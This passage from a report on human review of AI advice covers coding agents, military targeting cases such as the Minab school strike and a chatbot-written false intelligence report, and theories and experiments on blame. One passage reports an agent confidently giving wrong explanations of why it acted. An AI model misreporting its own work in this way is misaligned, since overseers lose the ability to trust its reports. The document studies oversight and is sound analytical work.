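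How closely developers checked the agent's code depended on what was at stake. One read and approved every line going into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several found it harder to understand code they had not written, and each correction meant reviewing the whole result again.

Interviews cannot show how many errors these shortcuts let through. In the laboratory study of Python programmers, participants missed most of the defects that the supplied tests did not detect, so relying on tests is risky when nobody has checked what they cover. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would leave more to review at the end.

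The planning stage resembles a centaur, because a person sets the aim and the limits. If the developer then accepts whatever the AI returns, the arrangement can become closer to a minotaur. A minister who approves the terms of an analysis but reads only its summary is in a similar position.

Organisations can redesign review work to make it less tedious, but a better interface does not settle what reviewers should look for. In the three-month study of university tutors, Faas and colleagues added six features to the review software after two months. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. But they still disagreed about how the learning assistant should behave, and some gave it contradictory feedback. Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to decide how it should behave. Otherwise, the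 decision falls to whichever reviewer opens the conversation. The tutors' feedback led to only one change in the assistant during the study.

Reviewers face a harder problem when an agent's account of its own work is wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that about 10% of the time an agent was wrong about why it had done something, and that it sounded so confident that the mistake did not show. A poor analysis can also look sound. A minister who receives a thin analysis of fuel rationing has no better version to compare it with and may conclude that rationing has little to offer. The ministry could check for this by sometimes giving the system questions whose answers officials already know.

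## Case reports: military warning and targeting decisions

Armies cannot run randomised trials of AI advice in combat, so most public evidence about its use there comes from case reports, which are detailed accounts of single events by inquiries, journalists and the people involved. These reports can show how an error passed from one person to the next and who had a chance to stop it. They give little idea of how common such errors are, because events tend to become well known only when they end in disaster or come close.

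### Three cases before 2026

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. His job was to pass such warnings to leaders who would have had only minutes to respond, but he reported a malfunction instead. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and the ground radars had detected none. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket launches.

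*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who want a human in the loop on nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. Petrov had what a good reviewer needs, including a second source of evidence and a clear idea of what a real attack would look like. But he later admitted that he had never been certain. He also told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, so another officer on the same shift might have passed the warning on.

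Doubting a warning can also end in disaster. On 7 December 1941, US Army radar operators in Hawaii reported a large formation of approaching aircraft, and an officer who was expecting American bombers told them not to worry. He had a plausible reason to think the alarm was false, as Petrov had when he correctly judged his own alarm to be false, but the aircraft were Japanese and on their way to attack Pearl Harbor.

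During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March the software classified a British Tornado as a missile heading for a battery's radar, and the battery fired. An inquiry by Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given little attention to false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

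Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how a false missile track appeared and a commander ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The commander did not mean to fire yet, but the software was in automatic mode, so the battery fired once the launchers were ready. The people in charge had the power to stop the system but did not know what state it was in.

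A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. With that many sorties, a system that misread only one in 10,000 would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real threats. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

In Gaza, reviewers reportedly had less time than the Patriot crew. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to Keating, the magazine found that staff often served as a "rubber stamp", despite evidence that the system was wrong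 up to 10% of the time.

If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a target's sex would identify any women among them, but not a man whom the system had mistaken for someone else. Spending longer on this check would not have helped, just as programmers who reran the supplied tests did not find silent defects.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The army's account conflicts with the officers' over what the system does, but less over review times, because requiring independent examination does not determine how long officers spend on it. The army's records of each approval would be much better evidence than the officers' recollections or the rule.

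### What Maven does

US forces relied on a much broader system, the Maven Smart System, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Made by the software company Palantir, it combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), it supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

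CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the steps the Pentagon has shown in public. A user selects a target that the AI has detected and sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby. The user then compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Maven can also suggest and rank targets, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. At the time of the strikes, it used Anthropic's language model Claude to scan and summarise documents. The Pentagon later planned to move its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

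According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old and may understate what the system can do now. They also concern finding targets such as hidden missile launchers, so they are of little use for understanding the strike on the Minab school, where the military already knew the building existed but had the wrong record of its use.

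### How a school stayed on file as a military site

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Defense One (2026) reported the Pentagon's preliminary finding that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to ProPublica, maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013.

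Anyone who looked at recent satellite images could have seen the change at the school site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026. Commercial images appeared to show finished walls and separate entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

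In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation retold in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

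Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Defense One, planning staff usually then turn the target database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for the units that will attack.

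People had further chances to check the site. Albergotti's sources, who knew how the military selects fixed targets, said that military lawyers scrutinise the target list and that reviewers recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices something odd can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. An optional process called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this process on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether Central Command used it.

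On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds.

| Stage | How someone could have caught the error | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the database | Analysts compare the entry with newer images | Why several reviews did not correct it |
| The 2019 note | The analyst or a supervisor sends the correction to whoever maintains the target database | Whether anyone else read the note |
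| Building the target list | Staff check the site against maps and the "no-strike list" of protected places | Whether the school was on that list |
| Planning in Maven | A user opens the underlying record and asks how old it is | Whether Maven proposed the site or only processed an existing entry |
| Final review | A reviewer compares images or searches the internet | Whether anyone asked for an image comparison or full vetting |
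| Approval | The commander refuses to strike a site whose record nobody has recently verified | Who approved the strike and what they saw |

The six safeguards in the table were weaker than they look. Anyone at the later stages who relied on the official record would have seen a military building, so several approvals could all rest on one mistake. Amin and colleagues describe this problem of overlap. The 2019 note was the independent evidence the reviewers needed, but it was in a system that the target database could not access.

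According to Erfan, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site. Maven raised no alert, and if these staff took that as reassurance, they made an error of omission. Anyone who searched could have found contrary evidence, though these staff may not have had time to search or known they needed to.

### Eighty-six seconds per target

US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to Al-Monitor (2026), which also cites an estimate that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in turn for 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams dividing the list between them would have about 29 minutes.

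| Targets per day | Time per target, one team | Time per target, twenty teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 500 | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 300 | 4.8 minutes | 96 minutes |

These figures show how quickly a larger target list uses up review time, but they are not estimates of the time reviewers actually had. Reviewers could do some of their work before the day of the attack. If twenty teams had spread the final checks over the previous 48 hours, they would have had nearly an hour for each target, though meals, sleep and difficult cases would have reduced that.

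A reviewer with 86 seconds can read an entry and confirm that the coordinates match, but comparing photographs from different years takes longer. A reviewer with 29 minutes could compare the photographs and also search the internet, which would probably have been enough to identify the school. Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. *Counting the Bandages* assumes that each lookup takes three minutes. At that rate, one team could not complete a single check per target, while each of twenty teams could complete nine.

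Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. Analysts had reviewed the building over several years of peace, with no thousand-target deadline, and left its database entry unchanged. A slower campaign would have started from the same database, so more time would have saved the school only if reviewers had used it to check information outside the file.

Someone also chose the pace before any target reached a reviewer. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The systems do not address whether more strikes lead to strategic success, and in his view leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. This is one expert's reading of a war that was still going on. If he is right, people framed the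 problem, as a centaur design requires, but they framed it badly, and no reviewer of individual targets could have corrected that.

### Human error or reliance on AI

In March, Albergotti reported for the news site Semafor that humans were to blame for the strike, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. These sources pointed to the thousands of people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists long before a war. On this account, analysts missed visible changes and public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information. Unnamed officials had already told the New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause, and spoke of "human error in wartime", according to Arms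 Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Bloomberg's September investigation relied on officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry that the government has not published. Erfan and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) both summarise its findings that outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Erfan also lists staffing cuts. His newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and its headline claims that the Pentagon blames AI, but the findings he summarises do not support such a simple conclusion.

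The cuts affected staff whose job was to protect civilians. ProPublica reported that about 200 people had done this work and that around 90% of the effort had gone by early 2026. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Erfan adds that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

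Former staff told ProPublica that under the old arrangements they would have started mapping where civilians lived and updating the no-strike list months earlier. They have a reason to defend their programme, and critics had argued that existing rules already protected civilians and that more oversight could slow commanders down. But the work they describe directly addresses the mistake, because a specialist who starts by looking for schools uses different sources from a reviewer who starts with a list of military sites.

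The March reports mostly explain how a false entry got into the process, and the September reports add reasons why nobody removed it, so both can be true. A ministry could make the same two mistakes with fuel if a clerk left a closed depot in the official inventory and officials later assumed that the planning software would flag the error.

The accounts disagree about how the site came to be on the strike list. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably come from a list that people had built over decades, and said the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. According to the Arms Control Association, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the school went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that, according to Bloomberg,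 Maven recommended the site.

These versions may describe different steps of one process. If Maven took an old entry from the database and gave it a high priority for the first day, a person originally chose the site and the system later recommended it. To confirm this, the published inquiry would have to show who or what selected the site at each step. For now, the outdated record is the best-supported cause, because even the accounts that disagree about AI include it. It is plausible that AI contributed, but the evidence comes largely from unnamed officials, who may prefer to put some of the blame on software or on those who cut the staff.

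A single case also cannot show what would have happened without Maven. US forces made a similar mistake without it in 2015, two years before Project Maven began, when a gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for over an hour. A military investigation found that several human and system errors had led the strike team to mistake the hospital for a Taliban target, according to ProPublica. On the other hand, without Maven, planners might have prepared fewer strikes for the first day and either left the school off the list or examined it more carefully.

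David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision, EconoTimes reported. Even if he is right, the officer may have had little chance to recognise the error and could become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. Bainbridge made a similar complaint about lost skills in industrial plants.

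### The dead, the UN finding and what changed

Reported death tolls range from 157 to at least 175. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes. Iranian state media gave 168, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Human Rights Watch, citing the New York Times, attributes the highest figure to Iranian authorities. Most of the dead were children, about 120 according to the Los Angeles Times and at least 123 according to Bloomberg.

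In September the UN mission, which the Human Rights Council had set up in 2022, said it had "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It based this finding on the Minab strike and another in Lamerd the same day. Central Command has denied responsibility for the Lamerd strike. The finding is not binding, but courts could eventually use the evidence.

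The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. That rules out a stray missile, but it does not establish that anyone knew the building was a school, because an accurate missile aimed from a false record would hit the same place. Human Rights Watch explains that the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and that a serious violation is a war crime if the person responsible acted deliberately or recklessly. The 2019 note therefore matters for accountability as well as engineering. Investigators would want to know who could have read it and whether commanders knew their database was unreliable.

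The US government has answered few of these questions in public. On 7 March President Trump blamed Iran for the strike without giving evidence. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the military opened an independent investigation that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, so outsiders cannot tell whether investigators recommended any sanctions. Human Rights Watch had called in March for the United States to discipline or prosecute those responsible. The Intercept reported that the remaining staff of the Civilian Protection Center were not allowed to investigate the strike.

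Central Command has nonetheless tightened its targeting rules and increased its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The company has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed.

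Such a function could catch another error like the one at Minab if it draws on sources outside the target database. Some targeting experts have suggested an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. If the function only rereads the military's own files, it may repeat their errors. It will also give staff more reason than they had in February to trust an entry when Maven flags nothing, so the cases it misses may get less human attention. Central Command could measure that effect by planting outdated entries in exercises and counting how many the software and the reviewers each catch.

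### The Chinese ship

The false information in the Minab case was in a human record, but a chatbot created the false information in another incident during the same war. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme had circulated across the US military in the spring.

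An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. CNN did not name the chatbot, so outsiders cannot tell whether a better model would have avoided the mistake.

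The analyst had the first and easiest chance to catch the error, by reading the intelligence behind the chatbot's answer and looking for the item that supported the claim about nuclear components. Such a claim needs checking because nuclear weapons components are a very rare cargo, so even a chatbot that seldom errs could be wrong about most of the ships it flags, as with the rare disease in Amin and colleagues' example.

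The second use of AI made the error harder for others to catch. A cautious reader may recognise a raw chatbot answer and want to know where it came from, but in the usual format the claim looked like the work of an analyst who had weighed the evidence. A supervisor could have asked for the original sources before the report went out, and the commanders who received it could have done the same before they sent forces.

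They prepared to intercept the ship instead. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces part of CNN's account, in which two of four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and two of the four said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

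Human review therefore missed the mistake at the start and caught it only at the end. CNN's account does not establish who took the closer look, what made them suspicious or which evidence exposed the mistake. If it was a routine check before every boarding, other commands could copy the safeguard. But the military may just have been lucky, as the Soviet Union was with Petrov, that one officer found the claim odd. CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying.

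Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That reasonably describes the analyst's mistake if the analyst had intelligence that contradicted the chatbot, but nobody has shown this. The term fits the commanders less well because they apparently did not know that AI had written the report, so they were trusting a colleague and a familiar format. Unlike the cadets in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, who relied more on well-tested sources, commanders who receive an unlabelled report cannot tell how reliable its source is.

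Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always passed on claims without explaining where the data came from or how uncertain they were. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the underlying sources. Labelling reports that AI helped to write would solve only part of this problem, particularly once nearly every report carries the label. Readers need to be able to trace each important claim to the intercept, photograph or document behind it.

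According to The Maritime Executive, sources told CNN that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for catching them. Schuler adds that different organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures. These claims should carry less weight than the number of articles repeating them suggests, because all the public accounts rely on one CNN report with four anonymous sources. Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The remark that the intelligence report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Boarding the ship would have been a serious incident, but no one can know how China would have responded.

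### The decisions that nobody reports

To apply the simple model of review, an army would need to count how often reviewers catch or miss errors and how often they accept or reject correct recommendations. Petrov and the officials who stopped the boarding caught errors, the Patriot crews and the reviewers in the Minab case missed them, and an officer dismissed a correct radar warning before Pearl Harbor. Adding up such cases would not give these rates, because journalists and historians chose them for their consequences.

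The two most common outcomes of review are probably the least visible, because correctly approving a strike on a missile launcher doesn't make news, and neither does removing a clinic from a target list. The public accounts don't show how many protected sites reviewers removed before the first day of the Iran war. If they had removed 50, Minab would still be a terrible failure, but of a process that usually caught such errors. If they had removed none, that would be evidence that the review was a formality.

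Central Command could check its staff's targeting decisions by drawing a random sample of approved and rejected targets and having a separate team investigate each one. That team would need newer images, local maps and other sources that the original reviewers did not use. A team that used only the target database would have marked the decision on the Minab school as correct.

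## Who can be held responsible: the theories and the studies of blame

An inquiry can establish every step that led to a bad decision without settling who deserves the blame. Moral philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame only if they had enough control to contribute to the harm and understood the situation well enough to know what they were doing.

A person can hold an office without meeting either condition. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) separates role responsibility, meaning the duties that come with a job, from causal responsibility, which requires some control over the system and its results. The energy minister has role responsibility for the fuel reserve from the day they are appointed. Whether they also deserve blame for a disastrous release depends on what they could have known and changed.

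### How AI advice strains control and knowledge

AI advice can reduce a person's control while leaving them free to refuse. Annett and Giordano point out in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that a system that ranks courses of action influences what people see before they start to deliberate. Suppose the system offers the minister three release schedules and leaves out rationing. The minister can reject all three, but won't consider rationing unless someone in the room thinks of it.

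Many AI systems are opaque, which limits what their users can know. Wood and Rebera note that some are opaque only in practice, because users lack the skill or time to examine them, while others are beyond anyone's understanding. A vendor that retrains its model every few weeks may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it. Still, ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have found out. A minister may never understand how a model computes a forecast, but can ask how often its forecasts have been wrong and what instructions it was given.

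Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how losing options affects people's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone run into ten emergencies. Each time, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of six possible actions available, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, and felt they had understood less. There was no significant difference between participants with two, four or six options.

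A designer could misuse this result by adding a second option for show, so that reviewers feel responsible without having more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their participants could always reject every action, but did so less than 2% of the time, probably because rejecting them all could not save the drone. An official who can only approve a release or delay it while ambulances run out of fuel is in a similar position. The participants were novices with nothing at stake, and their feeling responsible does not show that they were.

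### The responsibility gap and three replies

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap that opens when "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem* (2025)). Robert Sparrow applied the problem to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if such a weapon commits a war crime, it seems unfair to blame programmers or commanders for behaviour they could not predict, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) finds the same gap in decision support systems, where a person and a machine decide jointly and their contributions are hard to separate.

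Some philosophers reply that the gap closes if one considers earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, add that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. By the same reasoning, a commander remains responsible for sending out a poorly tested weapon, and a designer for hiding a known fault, even if neither could foresee the particular harm.

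This reply works well for negligence, but less well when everyone acted reasonably. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, the presence of civilians, whether an enemy could take over its software and whether staff could switch it off in time. If no general has the time or training to consider all this, writing the duty into a manual does not make a general blameworthy for failing to do so.

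The people involved can also agree in advance to take on responsibility that would otherwise belong to nobody, which *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* calls shared responsibilization. A ministry and its vendor, for example, could agree before any crisis who will explain a failure and who will compensate the people it harms. Those people would then have someone to turn to even if nobody was at fault. But the stronger party could write the agreement so that the weaker one takes the blame.

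Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Moral choices are often tragic, because duties conflict and no option satisfies them all. If the remaining fuel can supply either rural ambulances or hospital generators, even a minister who chooses well may leave someone to die. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by facing it and accepting responsibility, or by passing it to somebody else, and autonomous machines offer another way to pass it on.

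That may spare an official from carrying the choice for life. But many of the failures that lead people to look for someone to blame involve no dilemma. An outdated inventory, for example, is a mistake. Someone also has to tell the machine how to rank ambulances against generators, so a person still makes the tragic choice at an earlier stage.

### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a technology fails, the nearest human operator can protect it by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

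Elish's main cases are accidents in which operators made real mistakes. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off the emergency pumps, believing there was too much water, and part of the core melted. Early news coverage was mostly about human error and much less about the design of the control room. It emerged only later that managers had let a recurring fault with clogged filters continue.

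On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the aircraft's angle to the airflow became so steep that the computer rejected the reading, then sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives pilots enough time to take over, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

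Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misclassified her. The car was a Volvo whose built-in safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they were off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down, possibly at a video. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

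Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most likely to become moral crumple zones just after a highly publicised accident that they seem to have had a chance to prevent and in which the technology worked as designed. These few cases show how the pattern arises but not how common it is.

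In the fuel case, a minister has lawyers, staff and a public platform, so the duty official who clicked "approve" at 3 a.m. is much more likely to become the moral crumple zone.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, largely because a person can be in the loop without controlling anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the phrase into two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

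Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so its behaviour would change if either did. Good results alone do not prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf.

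Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and why others may justly hold that person to account for its effects. For example, programmers might know that a weapon is unreliable but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No one then meets both conditions, so there is a responsibility gap.

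Both conditions can apply to advice as well as weapons, and *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, uses them to discuss software that supports clinical decisions. Suppose a minister is about to approve an AI-drafted plan to release ten days' fuel, mainly to keep ambulances running. To test tracking, staff could change the aim to holding down petrol prices and see whether the plan changes. They could then restore the aim, tell the system that a second port has closed, and check the plan again. A plan can also be right for the wrong reason. If the system has learned to base releases on petrol prices, its plans will look sensible as long as prices are high whenever ambulances are short of fuel. They will fail when a price cap keeps petrol cheap while ambulances run out of fuel.

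The tracing condition fails if the vendor's engineers know that the forecasts are poor after storms but leave the decision to the ministry, and the minister accepts responsibility in the belief that the forecasts are good. The minister could not learn of the problem by reading the plan more carefully, because the plan does not mention it. The condition would hold if the ministry's chief analyst had tested the system, understood its limits and agreed to answer for that assessment.

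The definition has limits as a standard for governments. One well-informed engineer can satisfy the tracing condition even if citizens cannot question or remove that engineer. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons should count, so ministers who disagree about the purpose of the reserve may disagree about whether the system is under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose.

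### Integrators

The engineers and the minister in that example may never meet. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) examines the people who connect the two groups in decisions on whether to go to war. These integrators fit an AI system into an existing organisation and translate between the developers who build it and the political or military leaders who use it. After a failure, people tend to blame a design fault or user error, and so overlook the integrators.

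A sound tool can fail because of how an organisation uses it. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese forces kept using the same codewords for locations. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" meant Midway, so US forces broadcast a false report that the island was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues argue that better training in using the codes would have led to safer habits.

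Integrating AI into a decision about war is harder than designing a code. An intercepted message reveals that a code has failed, but nobody can observe what would have happened if a country had not gone to war. There are also too few users for the usual tests of competing designs. A minister who uses the system can overrule an integrator or end a consultant's contract, which gives integrators a reason to keep quiet about problems.

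Müller and colleagues want organisations to involve integrators before developers build the model, give integrators mandatory training for the role, and treat their work as senior and safety-critical. They also recommend structured discussions between integrators and leaders, minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities, and clear rules of accountability. They want integrators to document the system, explain its limits to users, monitor it after launch and have a plan for shutting it down.

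The paper rates each group's competence in ten areas. Leaders are weak at understanding and using the system's output, and at recognising what problem the system is meant to solve. Integrators are weak only in emergency response, but developers are weak there too, a gap that would show in a crisis. The ratings are based on the researchers' experience of advising technical experts, and nobody has tested whether the recommendations prevent bad decisions.

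### Whom people blame in experiments

In a study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. The jurors read about radiologists sued for missing a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether jurors learned the AI's error rate.

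The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the brain-bleed case. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. When both had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears were wrong cut support for the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is nearly perfect unless they learn otherwise.

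How the radiologist worked with the AI also affected blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, used a case in which the AI correctly flagged the bleed and the radiologist rejected the warning. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the difference came from how jurors judged the radiologist's process.

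Other experiments varied what the AI recommended. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave American adults a case in which a chemotherapy dose harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician had followed or rejected the advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German adults and physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the physician's decision was.

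| Participants | Followed standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Followed unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for German physicians in the fourth column, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

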